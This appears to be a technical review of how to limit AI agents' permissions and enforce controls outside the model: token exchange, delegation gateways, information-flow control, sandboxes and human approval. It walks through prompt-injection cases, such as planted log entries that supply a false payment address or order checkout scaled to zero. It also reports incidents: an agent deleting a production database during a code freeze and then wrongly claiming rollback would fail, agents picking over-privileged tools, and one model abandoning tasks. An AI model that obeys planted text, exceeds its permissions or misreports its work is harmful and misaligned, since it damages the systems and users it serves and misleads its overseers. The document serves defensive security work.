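| How the shop would withdraw access | End the engineer's session, which may also interrupt the engineer's work | Disable the account, which stops the agent for everyone | Revoke the token or let it expire, which leaves other tasks running |

Letting an agent use its user's login is the easiest option to set up and the most dangerous. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant that uses a common type of GitHub token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but the token gives it roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and covers every repository its user can open. They cite a reported attack in which text in a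 public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this.

A service account separates the agent's actions from the engineer's, and its role can be narrow, although AgentCore's default role was not. But the role is the same whoever makes the request, so a contractor with no right to change the payment address could ask the agent to change it. If the agent complies, it is a confused deputy, even without planted text.

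A token that names both the engineer and the agent can avoid this problem if the system that issues it allows only actions that both are permitted to take. The services that receive the token also have to check and record both names.

### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service without handing over the user's password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (also known as RFC 8693), extend it so that a program can trade one token for another. In the shop, an exchange could go like this:

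1. The engineer signs in, and the harness receives a token that represents the engineer. The harness also holds a token that represents the agent.
2. The harness sends both to an authorisation server, the system that issues the shop's tokens. The engineer's token is the "subject token" and the agent's is the "actor token". The harness also names the service it wants to use (the audience) and the operations it wants to perform there (the scope).
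3. The server validates both tokens and applies the shop's policy. The engineer's token may contain a statement of who is allowed to act for the engineer, which the server can check.
4. If it approves the request, the server returns a new token, normally with its lifetime. If the scope differs from the one requested, the server must say so. The new token can name the engineer as its subject and the agent as the current actor.
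5. The harness presents the new token to the service, which can refuse it if it has expired, was meant for another service or does not cover the operation.

The actor token is optional. If the harness sends only the engineer's token, the new token identifies only the engineer, and the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from the engineer. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. An impersonation token can have a narrow scope and a short life, so it is safer than the engineer's full login, but as with the login, the log doesn't show whether the agent or the engineer acted.

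Requesting one token for several services can grant more access than intended, because every scope applies at every service. If the harness needs to read logs and change the cluster, and requests both scopes for both services in one token, the agent can also change the logs. Requesting a separate token for each service, with only the scope needed there, would avoid this.

Lifetime matters because an exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. Cancelling the engineer's token cancels the agent's only if the shop's system passes cancellations on. In the standard's examples, new tokens last a minute or an hour.

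The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Audience and scope are optional in the request, and the shop's policy determines what the server grants. If that policy copies the engineer's full permissions into every token, the shop gets a better audit log but no protection from a hijacked agent.

### Why permission should only shrink

Suppose the operational agent starts a sub-agent to read the logs. The sub-agent is the part of the system most likely to be hijacked because it constantly reads text written by strangers, yet it only needs permission to read. With an unchanged copy of its parent's token, it could also restart checkout. If a sub-agent could receive more permission than its parent, an attacker who hijacked the parent could gain authority by delegating a task. Permission should therefore stay the same or shrink each time one agent delegates work to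 another.

Reducing a sub-agent's permissions does not fully protect against planted text, because the sub-agent may include that text in its report to the parent agent, which still has permission to restart checkout.

Token exchange can record a chain of agents by nesting their names inside the token. But under the standard, a service may base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier agents are listed for information only, so the service cannot refuse a request because an agent it distrusts appears earlier in the chain.

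Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a gateway that computes the reduction itself. The gateway holds a signed record of what each agent may do, called its scope, which has four parts: permitted resources $R$, permitted types of action $A$, permitted classes of data $D$, and forbidden combinations of actions $X$. When an agent delegates, the gateway combines the agent's scope with the scope of the sub-agent's role:

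$$R_{\text{sub}} = R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{role}} \qquad X_{\text{sub}} = X_{\text{agent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

The sets $A$ and $D$ follow the same rule as $R$.

The sub-agent can use only what both scopes permit and must obey the prohibitions in either. It also inherits what remains of the parent's budget, which limits things such as irreversible actions and further delegation. Muruaga proves that under these rules the set of resources an agent can affect never grows along the chain.

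Narrow permissions don't stop an agent from combining permitted actions in harmful ways, so the gateway also checks a list of forbidden combinations. It can let the shop's agent read customers' details or write a ticket for the contractor, but refuse the ticket once the agent has read the details, because the ticket could reveal them.

### How Bounded Agents performed

Muruaga assumes an attacker who can plant text, fully control one agent or tool server, test which requests succeed, and continue for a whole session. The attacker cannot compromise the gateway, its policies or the audit store, and cannot forge signatures.

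In the main experiment, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the attack did not depend on fooling a model. The experiment covered 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. The gateway reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered something, such as a calendar or a scheduled payment.

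On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. That result depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. Removing a single pair let 39.9% of the attempts through. The gateway missed 60.4% of the benchmark's "direct harm" attacks, which need only one permitted action with a harmful value. A false payment address in the shop would be one such attack.

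Across 949 pairings, the gateway's security controls lowered the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them all. In the banking tasks, refusing them all lowered completion from 68.8% to 50.0%.

These benchmarks mostly test the rules on combinations and on the declared purpose of a session. The evidence for shrinking permissions along a chain is the proof and 99 scripted scenarios with two to eight handovers, all of which came out as predicted. Muruaga designed the scenarios, which show that the code follows the theory but don't show that real teams of agents can still get their work done. One known gap is that the gateway discards its record of past actions when a session ends, so an attacker can read data in one session and send it in another.

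### Predicting what a task will need

Least privilege requires someone to know which permissions a task needs before it starts. That is easy for a backup script, but harder when an engineer asks an agent why an online shop's checkout is failing. The cause could be memory, the database or a network route, and investigating each requires different permissions. The shop can grant them all in advance or make the agent ask each time. If the agent asks often, people may approve requests without checking them carefully. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

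Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small language model can predict from a task's description which permissions the task needs. The data were 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments, and each task was labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

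Limiting agents to the permissions their department might need removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted excess exposure. Adding the small model's prediction of what each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%, but that figure includes permissions the model removed by mistake. The model withheld something the agent needed in 21% of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, given a few examples, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Before the test, Noyan set a standard for real deployment that included a limit: needed permissions had to be withheld in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met the full standard at any setting.

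Fault-finding would probably be harder still, because the description names a symptom, and the agent only learns which permissions it needs along the way.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose letting an agent's authority expand temporarily during a task. The agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can get more within limits set by its owner, such as read access to a repository for up to an hour or write access for up to 20 minutes. This extra authority uses up a budget that refills slowly, and the agent can see how much of the budget each option would use before choosing. If the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

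The price per minute is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1-\varphi}\sum_g h_g\,w_g$$

Each borrowed permission $g$ has a weight $w_g$ of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The fraction $\varphi$ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input together with sensitive data and the ability to change or send something. Microsoft advises against this same combination in build workflows.

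In the worked example, an agent that has read public bug reports has one of the three elements, so $\varphi$ is 1/3 and reading a public repository's code costs 1.5 units per minute. Writing to that repository adds a second element and raises the price to 12 units per minute. An agent that reads for 14 minutes, adds write access for another six and then returns both permissions spends 93 units. Requesting both permissions at the start for the full 20 minutes would cost 240.

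The authors also simulate a hijacked agent that tries to collect private repositories. It collects eight before the budget blocks the ninth, and the rule on combinations stops it from publishing them. The authors chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and report no measurements of task success or excess permission.

Under the rule on combinations, the shop's operational agent could not restart checkout in a session where it had read the logs, because they contain strangers' search terms and customers' details. Giving up its read permission would not help, because the agent would already have seen the data. The shop would need an owner's exception, or a trusted step that removes the sensitive or untrusted text before a separate session restarts checkout.

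The budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but an agent can leak a secret in seconds. The limit also holds only if everything the agent can do goes through the system that issues permissions, so an agent that finds a forgotten key in its environment would bypass the limit.

### Whether agents choose less powerful tools

The proposal assumes that agents will take prices into account. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because agents in the test it introduced often picked a more powerful tool than the task needed, especially after another tool had failed.

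Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, used the test's 544 scenarios to try out visible privilege labels. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, and three others use excessive authority, for example by writing directly to the database. All six work, but each ordinary tool fails temporarily on its first call. The researchers gave each tool a label showing its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10, told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool, or did both. The agent could ignore the labels and the instruction.

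The table shows the share of scenarios that the five larger models completed without using an over-powerful tool.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

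With labels alone, agents mostly tried more of the ordinary tools before using a powerful one, although a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. Claude scored low for a different reason. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which is safe but leaves the job undone. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

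Training can have a larger effect. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes a small model trained on 1,500 tasks to use only the authority each one required. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from one selected training run. Even at 0.79%, an agent that handles hundreds of tasks a day would regularly exceed its authority, so the organization would still need limits that do not depend on the model.

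### What AC4A enforces

AC4A, a system by Sharma and Grossman, can give an agent access to only part of an application. It applies the same permissions whether the agent calls a service directly or uses its website. In the browser, it covers forbidden parts of the page before the agent sees them.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with an agent that plans a trip. The agent had permission only to read the calendar for June 2026, so it could not read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user allowed that booking, and it needed further permission to read a credit card. Sharma and Grossman do not measure how AC4A affects task success or how much unnecessary permission remains.

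AC4A leaves someone else to predict which permissions a task needs. Permissions last until somebody removes them. If a user lets an agent edit one calendar event, the agent could later use the same permission to delete another event on that day. On a website, anything not mapped to a permission stays visible, so a redesigned page could expose data without warning.

### Standards in 2026

The MCP project released a new version of its protocol on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says the new version strengthens authorisation and that developers now download MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorisation optional. Its rules cover servers that agents reach over the web, and it says that servers communicating through a local program's standard input and output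 should not follow them. The Amazon Q attack used a server started on the developer's own machine.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has an established standard for token exchange but has not settled how agents should use it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across different kinds of token, or to mark what kind of actor it is. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of common rules for preserving and checking a chain of agents, and defines six ways to do it. Both are individual drafts that the IETF has not adopted as standards.

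Agent identity standards are needed most when agents from different organisations deal with each other, because no single organisation controls all the identities involved. In August, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, still listed these standards as a gap.

### Identity and intention

Even a perfect identity system shows only which agent is calling and for whom. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. A harder case is a request that the agent is authorized to make but makes for the wrong reason.

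Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix failing payments. The agent receives a token that names them both, lasts ten minutes and permits changes only to the checkout configuration. The agent reads a false log entry that gives a new address for the payment provider, and updates the configuration to use it. The token's signature, audience, scope and lifetime are all valid. The audit log records that the agent changed the address on the engineer's behalf, although the engineer never asked for that address.

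Muruaga tries to narrow this gap by having the person who starts a session declare its purpose, so that the gateway can refuse actions that don't fit. Of the 18 attacks that got past the gateway in the AgentDojo test, 14 succeeded because the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event. The false payment address would get through the same way, since the engineer asked for a change to checkout's configuration. To stop it, the shop has to check the address itself.

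## Enforcing limits outside the model

The shop's agent can hold a valid token and still write an attacker's address into the payment configuration. Several security models therefore assume that someone has already misled the agent, and use software that the agent cannot alter to approve or reject each change. In their review of agent permissions, Surapani and colleagues name this kind of enforcement, applied when an agent acts, as one of the two main unsolved problems.

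### One approved action, carried out once

KedgeFlow, a design from October 2026, divides each change among three components. The agent proposes the change. A trusted controller checks the proposal against the owner's policy and supporting evidence, such as monitoring data or an engineer's review, and signs a grant for that exact action. An enforcement gateway, which holds the credentials for the target system, then checks the grant and carries out the action. Planted text can change what the agent proposes, but the agent has no credentials to make the change itself.

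Suppose the shop's agent finds a faulty node and proposes to drain it, which means moving its Pods elsewhere and taking it out of service. *KedgeFlow* describes roughly this sequence:

1. The agent submits a proposal with two fixed values, the node's name and the version number of the node's record.
2. The controller approves it and issues a signed grant. The grant names the caller, the action, both values and an expiry time, and it refers to an allowance that works only once.
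3. The agent presents the grant to the gateway, which checks the signature and the caller and compares every value with the request.
4. The gateway marks the allowance as used, in a store that all gateways share.
5. It obtains a credential for the target, checks that the policy is still current, and sends the request.
6. The target drains the node only if the version number still matches, so an approval based on an old state of the node has no effect.

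A hijacked agent might get approval to drain a test node and then name the production database's node in its request. The gateway would find the mismatch at step 3 and refuse the request without using up the allowance.

Two copies of the agent might also present the same grant at the same time. If each gateway kept its own records, two gateways could both accept it as unused. The shared store processes the claims one at a time, so only one succeeds. A replacement grant for the same action uses the same allowance, so it does not permit a second drain.

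The hardest case is when the node drains but the reply never arrives, so the agent cannot tell whether the drain happened. Draining the node again would do little harm, but repeating a request to create a server or refund a customer could produce a second server or a second refund. The gateway therefore records the outcome as unknown and keeps the allowance marked as used, so it rejects a second attempt. Someone then has to find out what happened before approving another drain.

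In the main test, groups of 32 or 128 callers competed for the same allowances. They made 6,560 attempts on 82 allowances, and exactly one attempt per allowance succeeded. In another test, 32 simultaneous calls to the gateway produced a single drain. The gateway also refused swapped targets, altered parameters and a retry after a lost response.

These results show that the record-keeping works under easy conditions. Everything ran on one computer, the target was a mock, and scripts stood in for both the misled agent and most of the controller. In one test, the controller had a deliberately permissive policy. It approved a harmful drain, and the gateway carried it out with a valid grant. A false payment address would get through the same way if the shop's controller accepted a log entry as evidence.

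Grants that are reasonable individually can also cause an outage together. For example, a service that needs two of its three nodes can keep running if one is drained, but not if a second grant allows another to be drained at the same time. KedgeFlow would need shared reservations to prevent this, but the tested version has none. The gateway also stops making changes whenever the shared store is unavailable, which could happen during the outage that the agent is supposed to fix.

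*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested a simpler gateway. Its agents investigate attacks on a network and write reports, and an ordinary program acts only on reports that have the right format and request a listed action. In 18 trials against a simulated ransomware attack, the program accepted 13 reports and blocked the attacker's traffic. It rejected four malformed reports, and in the remaining trial the agent chose not to act. The drawback of strict checking is that the attack continues when a report is rejected.

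Barbieri and colleagues did not test prompt injection. They propose a further check that the telemetry contains the address to be blocked. This would catch an address the model invented, but perhaps not one an attacker planted in the telemetry.

### Tracking where data came from

A gateway can check a request against its approval, but this check doesn't show why the agent made the request. Information-flow control addresses that gap by labelling data with its origin and blocking actions that untrusted data has influenced.

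Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. It labels each piece of data as trusted (**T**) or untrusted (**U**). If a model produces *z* from inputs *x* and *y*, the labels combine:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

A summary of ten emails is labeled untrusted if even one of them is untrusted. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

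The basic rule for a tool call with consequences is

$$\ell_{\text{call}} \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \mathbf{T}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{call}}$ is the label on the decision to use the tool, and the others are the labels on the values passed to it. A program outside the model checks this condition before each call. An owner can exempt particular values, such as the body of a message.

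Applied to an ordinary agent, the rule would block nearly everything after the first email, because the email's label would spread to all the model's later output. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the main model. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack:

1. The main model requests the emails. FIDES stores them and gives the model only a name for them, `#read_emails_0`.
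2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever is stored under that name. FIDES stores the summary as `#query_llm_0` and labels it untrusted.
3. The main model calls the Slack tool with the recipient the user named and `#query_llm_0` as the message. The decision and the recipient both come from the user's request, so the call passes, and FIDES inserts the text.

An instruction hidden in one of the emails could distort the summary, but it could not change the recipient or add a tool call, because the main model never reads the instruction.

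The shop's agent could use the same method to post a summary of the night's errors for the engineers. Restarting checkout in response to the logs is harder because the decision itself depends on untrusted data. FIDES partly solves this by restricting the second model to a yes-or-no answer and letting the owner's policy accept that answer. An attacker could then cause an unnecessary restart but could not pass along a payment address.

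### What information-flow control costs

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Practical attacks succeeded when the policy checks were switched off, so hiding the data is not enough on its own. The added mechanisms alone reduced task success by 6.3% compared with a basic agent.

CaMeL, a related system, has the main model write a complete program before any outside data arrives. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites figures showing that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

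Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defended agents. A careful owner would make an undefended agent ask a person before every consequential action, so they consider it fairer to count the tasks each agent completes without asking. They tested four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, including their own system, Prudentia, which extends FIDES by telling the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them.

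| Agent | Tasks completed without human approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before each consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels and rules | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, planted text diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the WASP tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, don't depend on what the untrusted text contains, whereas an operations task such as finding out why checkout is failing does. The models tested are old, and newer ones would probably complete more tasks under the same rules.

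These ideas may not work as well when adapted to other agents. *INFUSE* tested a simplified control based on CaMeL's principle on agents that run shell commands, and the control barely changed how often attacks succeeded. Progent, a system of rules for tool calls, reduced the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The only added defence that clearly improved security was a model trained to resist injections. *INFUSE* tested its own adaptations rather than the original systems, so the results are weak evidence against CaMeL itself. They are a better reason for caution about adding a few of its checks to an agent with shell access.

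Labels also have to stay attached to data when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, protected three cooperating agents with CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents handled the text as data. The third received it inside a request from another agent, treated the whole request as its user's instruction, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% when labels were also kept between agents.

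### Asking who influenced an action

Two labels are crude for an organisation in which many people have different permissions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose recording who influenced an action and checking each of them against the organisation's existing permissions:

$$\text{allow}(a) \iff \text{every } u \in I(a) \text{ may perform } a$$

$I(a)$ is the recorded set of people and agents whose information influenced action $a$. If the set is unknown or empty, the system refuses.

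In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from Ben's report. The update goes ahead only if both Ava and Ben have permission to make it. In the shop, the agent could change the payment address based on a ticket from a finance manager with the authority to change it. It could not do so after reading a visitor's search term, even if nobody recognised the term as an attack. But the same rule would stop the agent from restarting checkout after reading the public logs.

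Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this rule prevents anyone from gaining authority through the agent if the record of influence is complete. They tested agents only on reading, so the results don't show how the rule works when agents make changes.

That record has the same problem as the provenance graph. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may paraphrase or translate an attacker's text, or let it affect the choice of tool without repeating any of it. The paper presents an auditing tool that tries to reconstruct the text's actual influence, but only after the event.

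### Isolation and network limits

An owner can also limit what a hijacked agent can contact. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) presents a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes, designed on the assumption that an attacker chooses every tool call.

The agent's Pods have no route to the Kubernetes API server. The network allows them to connect only to the gateway, the language model's endpoint and DNS. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and never return secrets in their output.

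Any script the agent writes runs in a separate sandbox, with no service-account token and normally no network access. An ordinary container shares its host machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let the script escape. Narasimha's sandboxes therefore use gVisor, which puts a separate program between the script and the kernel, or Kata Containers, which gives each Pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

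One of Narasimha's examples closely resembles the shop. An attacker writes a log line telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling checkout to zero copies, which would shut checkout down. An agent with read-only tools reads the log and passes a summary, marked as quoted data, to another agent that plans the response. If the planning agent still requests zero copies, the gateway's rules block the request. If the gateway is misconfigured, a second rule at the API server should block the change.

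As published, that second rule applies only to requests from service accounts in the agents' own namespace. In this architecture, the requests come from the tool servers, whose accounts are in a different namespace, so an engineer who copied the rule as printed would lose the backup protection. Extending the rule to those accounts would fix this, and Narasimha's list of components does call for rules that cover the tool servers.

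Narasimha reports no measurements of security or cost. The amount of work also depends on the cloud provider. Google's Kubernetes service has a managed sandbox for agents, and Microsoft's can run Pods in small virtual machines. Amazon's customers have to install and maintain a sandbox themselves, and they need extra software to limit traffic by host name.

These limits would stop the shop's agent from sending customers' details to an attacker's server, but not from copying them into a contractor's ticket, because the agent needs access to the ticketing system. Any sensitive data in the agent's context still goes to the company that runs the language model.

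If the shop rents a hosted agent, it normally has to trust the cloud operator too. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents Omega, which reduces that dependence by running agents in a virtual machine whose memory the hardware protects from the operator. The policy checks run in the same virtual machine at a higher privilege level than the agents, so a hijacked agent cannot alter them. The shop would instead have to trust AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware and the Omega software. Omega does not protect against physical attacks or prevent the operator from shutting it down.

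### Rules about the values in a change

The most direct defence against a false payment address is a list of approved addresses that the agent cannot edit. The gateway refuses any other address, however convincing the log entry is. Narasimha's rules work the same way when they let an agent scale a service to three copies but not to zero. The weakness is that someone has to think of each rule in advance and keep it up to date.

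Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much such rules help. They gave two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, office and industrial tasks with planted instructions. The 1.5B model attempted the attacker's action in 64% of the trials, and the 7B model in 84%. Rules tied to the user's task, which also restricted where confidential data could go, let the action through in 1.3% and 7.7% of the trials, respectively. The tests did not include attacks adapted to the defence.

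The quality of the rules matters a great deal. Aljumaily and colleagues checked four sets of rules against 33 variants of attack that would do harm if nothing stopped them:

| Rules | Variants let through |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on values | 18 |
| Hardened checks on values | 6 |
| Rules tied to the user's task | 1 |

Simple checks miss small tricks, such as adding a second recipient alongside an approved one or using a web address with the same ending as an approved address. Even the strictest rules cannot check content, so an agent with permission to write a report can write a false one.

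### Checking the network and limiting the rollout

Some harmful changes contain no forbidden value. A new firewall rule may look ordinary but open a path that should stay closed. Network engineers have long had programs that work out from a proposed configuration which machines could reach which others. The shop can use one to test its rule that only checkout may reach the payment service:

$$\forall s \neq \text{checkout}: \ \neg\,\text{reach}(s, \text{payment})$$

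Suppose the agent repairs checkout's connection by opening the payment service to a range of addresses that includes the catalogue service. The program finds the new path from the catalogue service to the payment service and rejects the change before it takes effect.

Bilal and colleagues point out that checking the final configuration is not enough, because a network can break its rules temporarily while a change is spreading. For example, if the agent removes the checkout service's old route before adding the new one, the service loses its connection for a while even though both the old and new configurations are correct. The checks therefore also have to cover the order of the steps.

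A staged rollout first applies a change to a small part of the system, often called a canary, and stops if certain measurements get worse. It catches honest mistakes well. If the agent sets the checkout service's memory limit too low, a few copies crash and the rollout stops before most customers notice.

A staged rollout is much less reliable against someone who wants the change to look successful. A server at the false payment address could accept every payment and report success, so checkout's error rate would fall. The shop would have to monitor something the attacker doesn't control, such as the money arriving in its bank account. Until it had that information, the attacker would receive the payments from the first stage.

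### Human approval

An approval is only useful if it applies to exactly what the person saw. In Narasimha's design, the gateway holds the call and shows an engineer the requester, the reason, the exact values and a preview of the effect. The approval covers only that call and expires. Before July 2026, Google's ADK did not compare approvals with the original calls in this way, so an attacker could forge approvals.

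There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers catch bad changes proposed by an agent. Kolluri and colleagues assume that reviewers stop every attack. Aljumaily and colleagues simulate reviewers with an assumed success rate, and the AIOpsDoom experiments had no reviewers. The vendor reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that they approve out of habit but does not prove it, since most of the requests may have been fine. Kolluri and colleagues also cite older research on this habit, known as confirmation fatigue.

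Reviewers are probably most reliable when they get few requests and can check them against another source. A finance manager who can look up the payment provider's address in a contract has a good chance of noticing a false one. An engineer woken at night is less likely to notice a problem, particularly if the only evidence is the log entry that misled the agent.

A hijacked agent can also keep submitting harmful requests. If a reviewer catches 90% of them and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is about 88%.

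In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, human approval without fixed rules let a severe action through in 92.6% of runs when reviewers never tired and in 100% when they did. One remedy is to refuse all further requests automatically after a set number. A limit of three lowers the chance in the example to about 27%, but it would also block a legitimate fourth request.

In the simulation, reviewing only the most dangerous actions added no protection when strict rules were in place, because the rules already blocked those actions. Reviewing minor actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the remaining harm by 62%. However, it produced more than one approval request for every two ordinary tasks, a workload that encourages reviewers to approve by habit.

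Information-flow control can reduce the number of approval requests, because a person has to approve only what the rules can't clear. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues with o3-mini, the total number of approvals for completed tasks fell from an average of 48.2 with the basic agent to 18.8 with FIDES. Prudentia also lets a person approve a source instead of an action. If an email asks for ten tasks, the person can read it once and mark it as trusted instead of approving ten separate steps, but a careless decision then lets all ten through.

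### The models applied to the shop

For the shop, a list of approved payment addresses is the obvious first step, because it takes little effort and stops the most profitable attack in the example. Network limits come next, since nobody has to predict what an attacker will ask for. The shop could then let the agent restart checkout a few times a day without approval and have a person review other configuration changes. Strict information-flow control suits the agent's summaries better than its repairs, because the repairs depend on the logs. These measures all work better if the shop also cleans its telemetry and gives the agent narrow, short-lived tokens.

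| Model | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs | What the shop must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, single-use grants | A swapped target, a reused approval, a blind retry | A false payment address that the controller approves | A controller and shared store to run, and no changes when the store is down | The controller, its evidence, the gateway and the store |
| Information-flow control | A log entry that picks the agent's next action or supplies an address | A misleading summary, or an unnecessary restart if the shop accepts yes-or-no answers | Fewer completed repairs, or more approvals | The labels, and the program that checks them |
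| Sandbox and network limits | Customers' details going to an attacker's server, or a script taking over a node | Details copied into a contractor's ticket, and changes that pass through the gateway | Setup and maintenance, which vary by cloud provider | The kernel or virtual machine, the network rules and the tool servers |
| Rules about values | A payment address that is not on the list, or scaling checkout to zero | Harmful changes that nobody wrote a rule for | Rules and lists to keep current | Whoever writes the rules, and the gateway |
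| Network invariants | A firewall change that exposes the payment service | A false address that checkout is able to reach | An accurate model of the network | The model of the network and the verifier |
| Staged rollout | A memory limit that crashes checkout | A false address that appears to work | Slower repairs, and harm to some customers first | The measurements that stop the rollout |
| Human approval | A change that the reviewer can check against another source | A convincing false diagnosis, or one of many repeated requests | Engineers' time and slower repairs | The reviewer's attention, and the screen that displays the request |

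## Agent errors, audit records and recovery

An agent can damage a system even when no one has planted instructions to mislead it. Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible", so they may misunderstand a task even when no input is malicious. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. In the better-documented cases, the model made a mistake, its permissions let the mistake take effect, and no safeguard stopped the change.

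### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his production database, which held the live data. Tom's Hardware reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

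The model made two errors. The second could have done more harm, since an owner who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. The permissions were at fault because they let an agent doing development work write to the production database. Replit had no automatic separation between development and production databases, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced one within days. The freeze also seems to have been only an instruction to the model. Replit has since developed a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code.

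### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, stopped working in one region. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to that report, engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports that Amazon said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

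These accounts emphasize different causes but are compatible. If both are accurate, the model erred by choosing a drastic repair, a misconfigured role allowed it, and no second person reviewed the change. Amazon has since made such review mandatory for production access. As Amazon rightly says, someone with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but the role doesn't explain why the tool chose deletion. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame something other than the tool.

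PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* adds Amazon's statement that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before acting. The statement does not establish whether the engineer had turned off these requests or approved the deletion.

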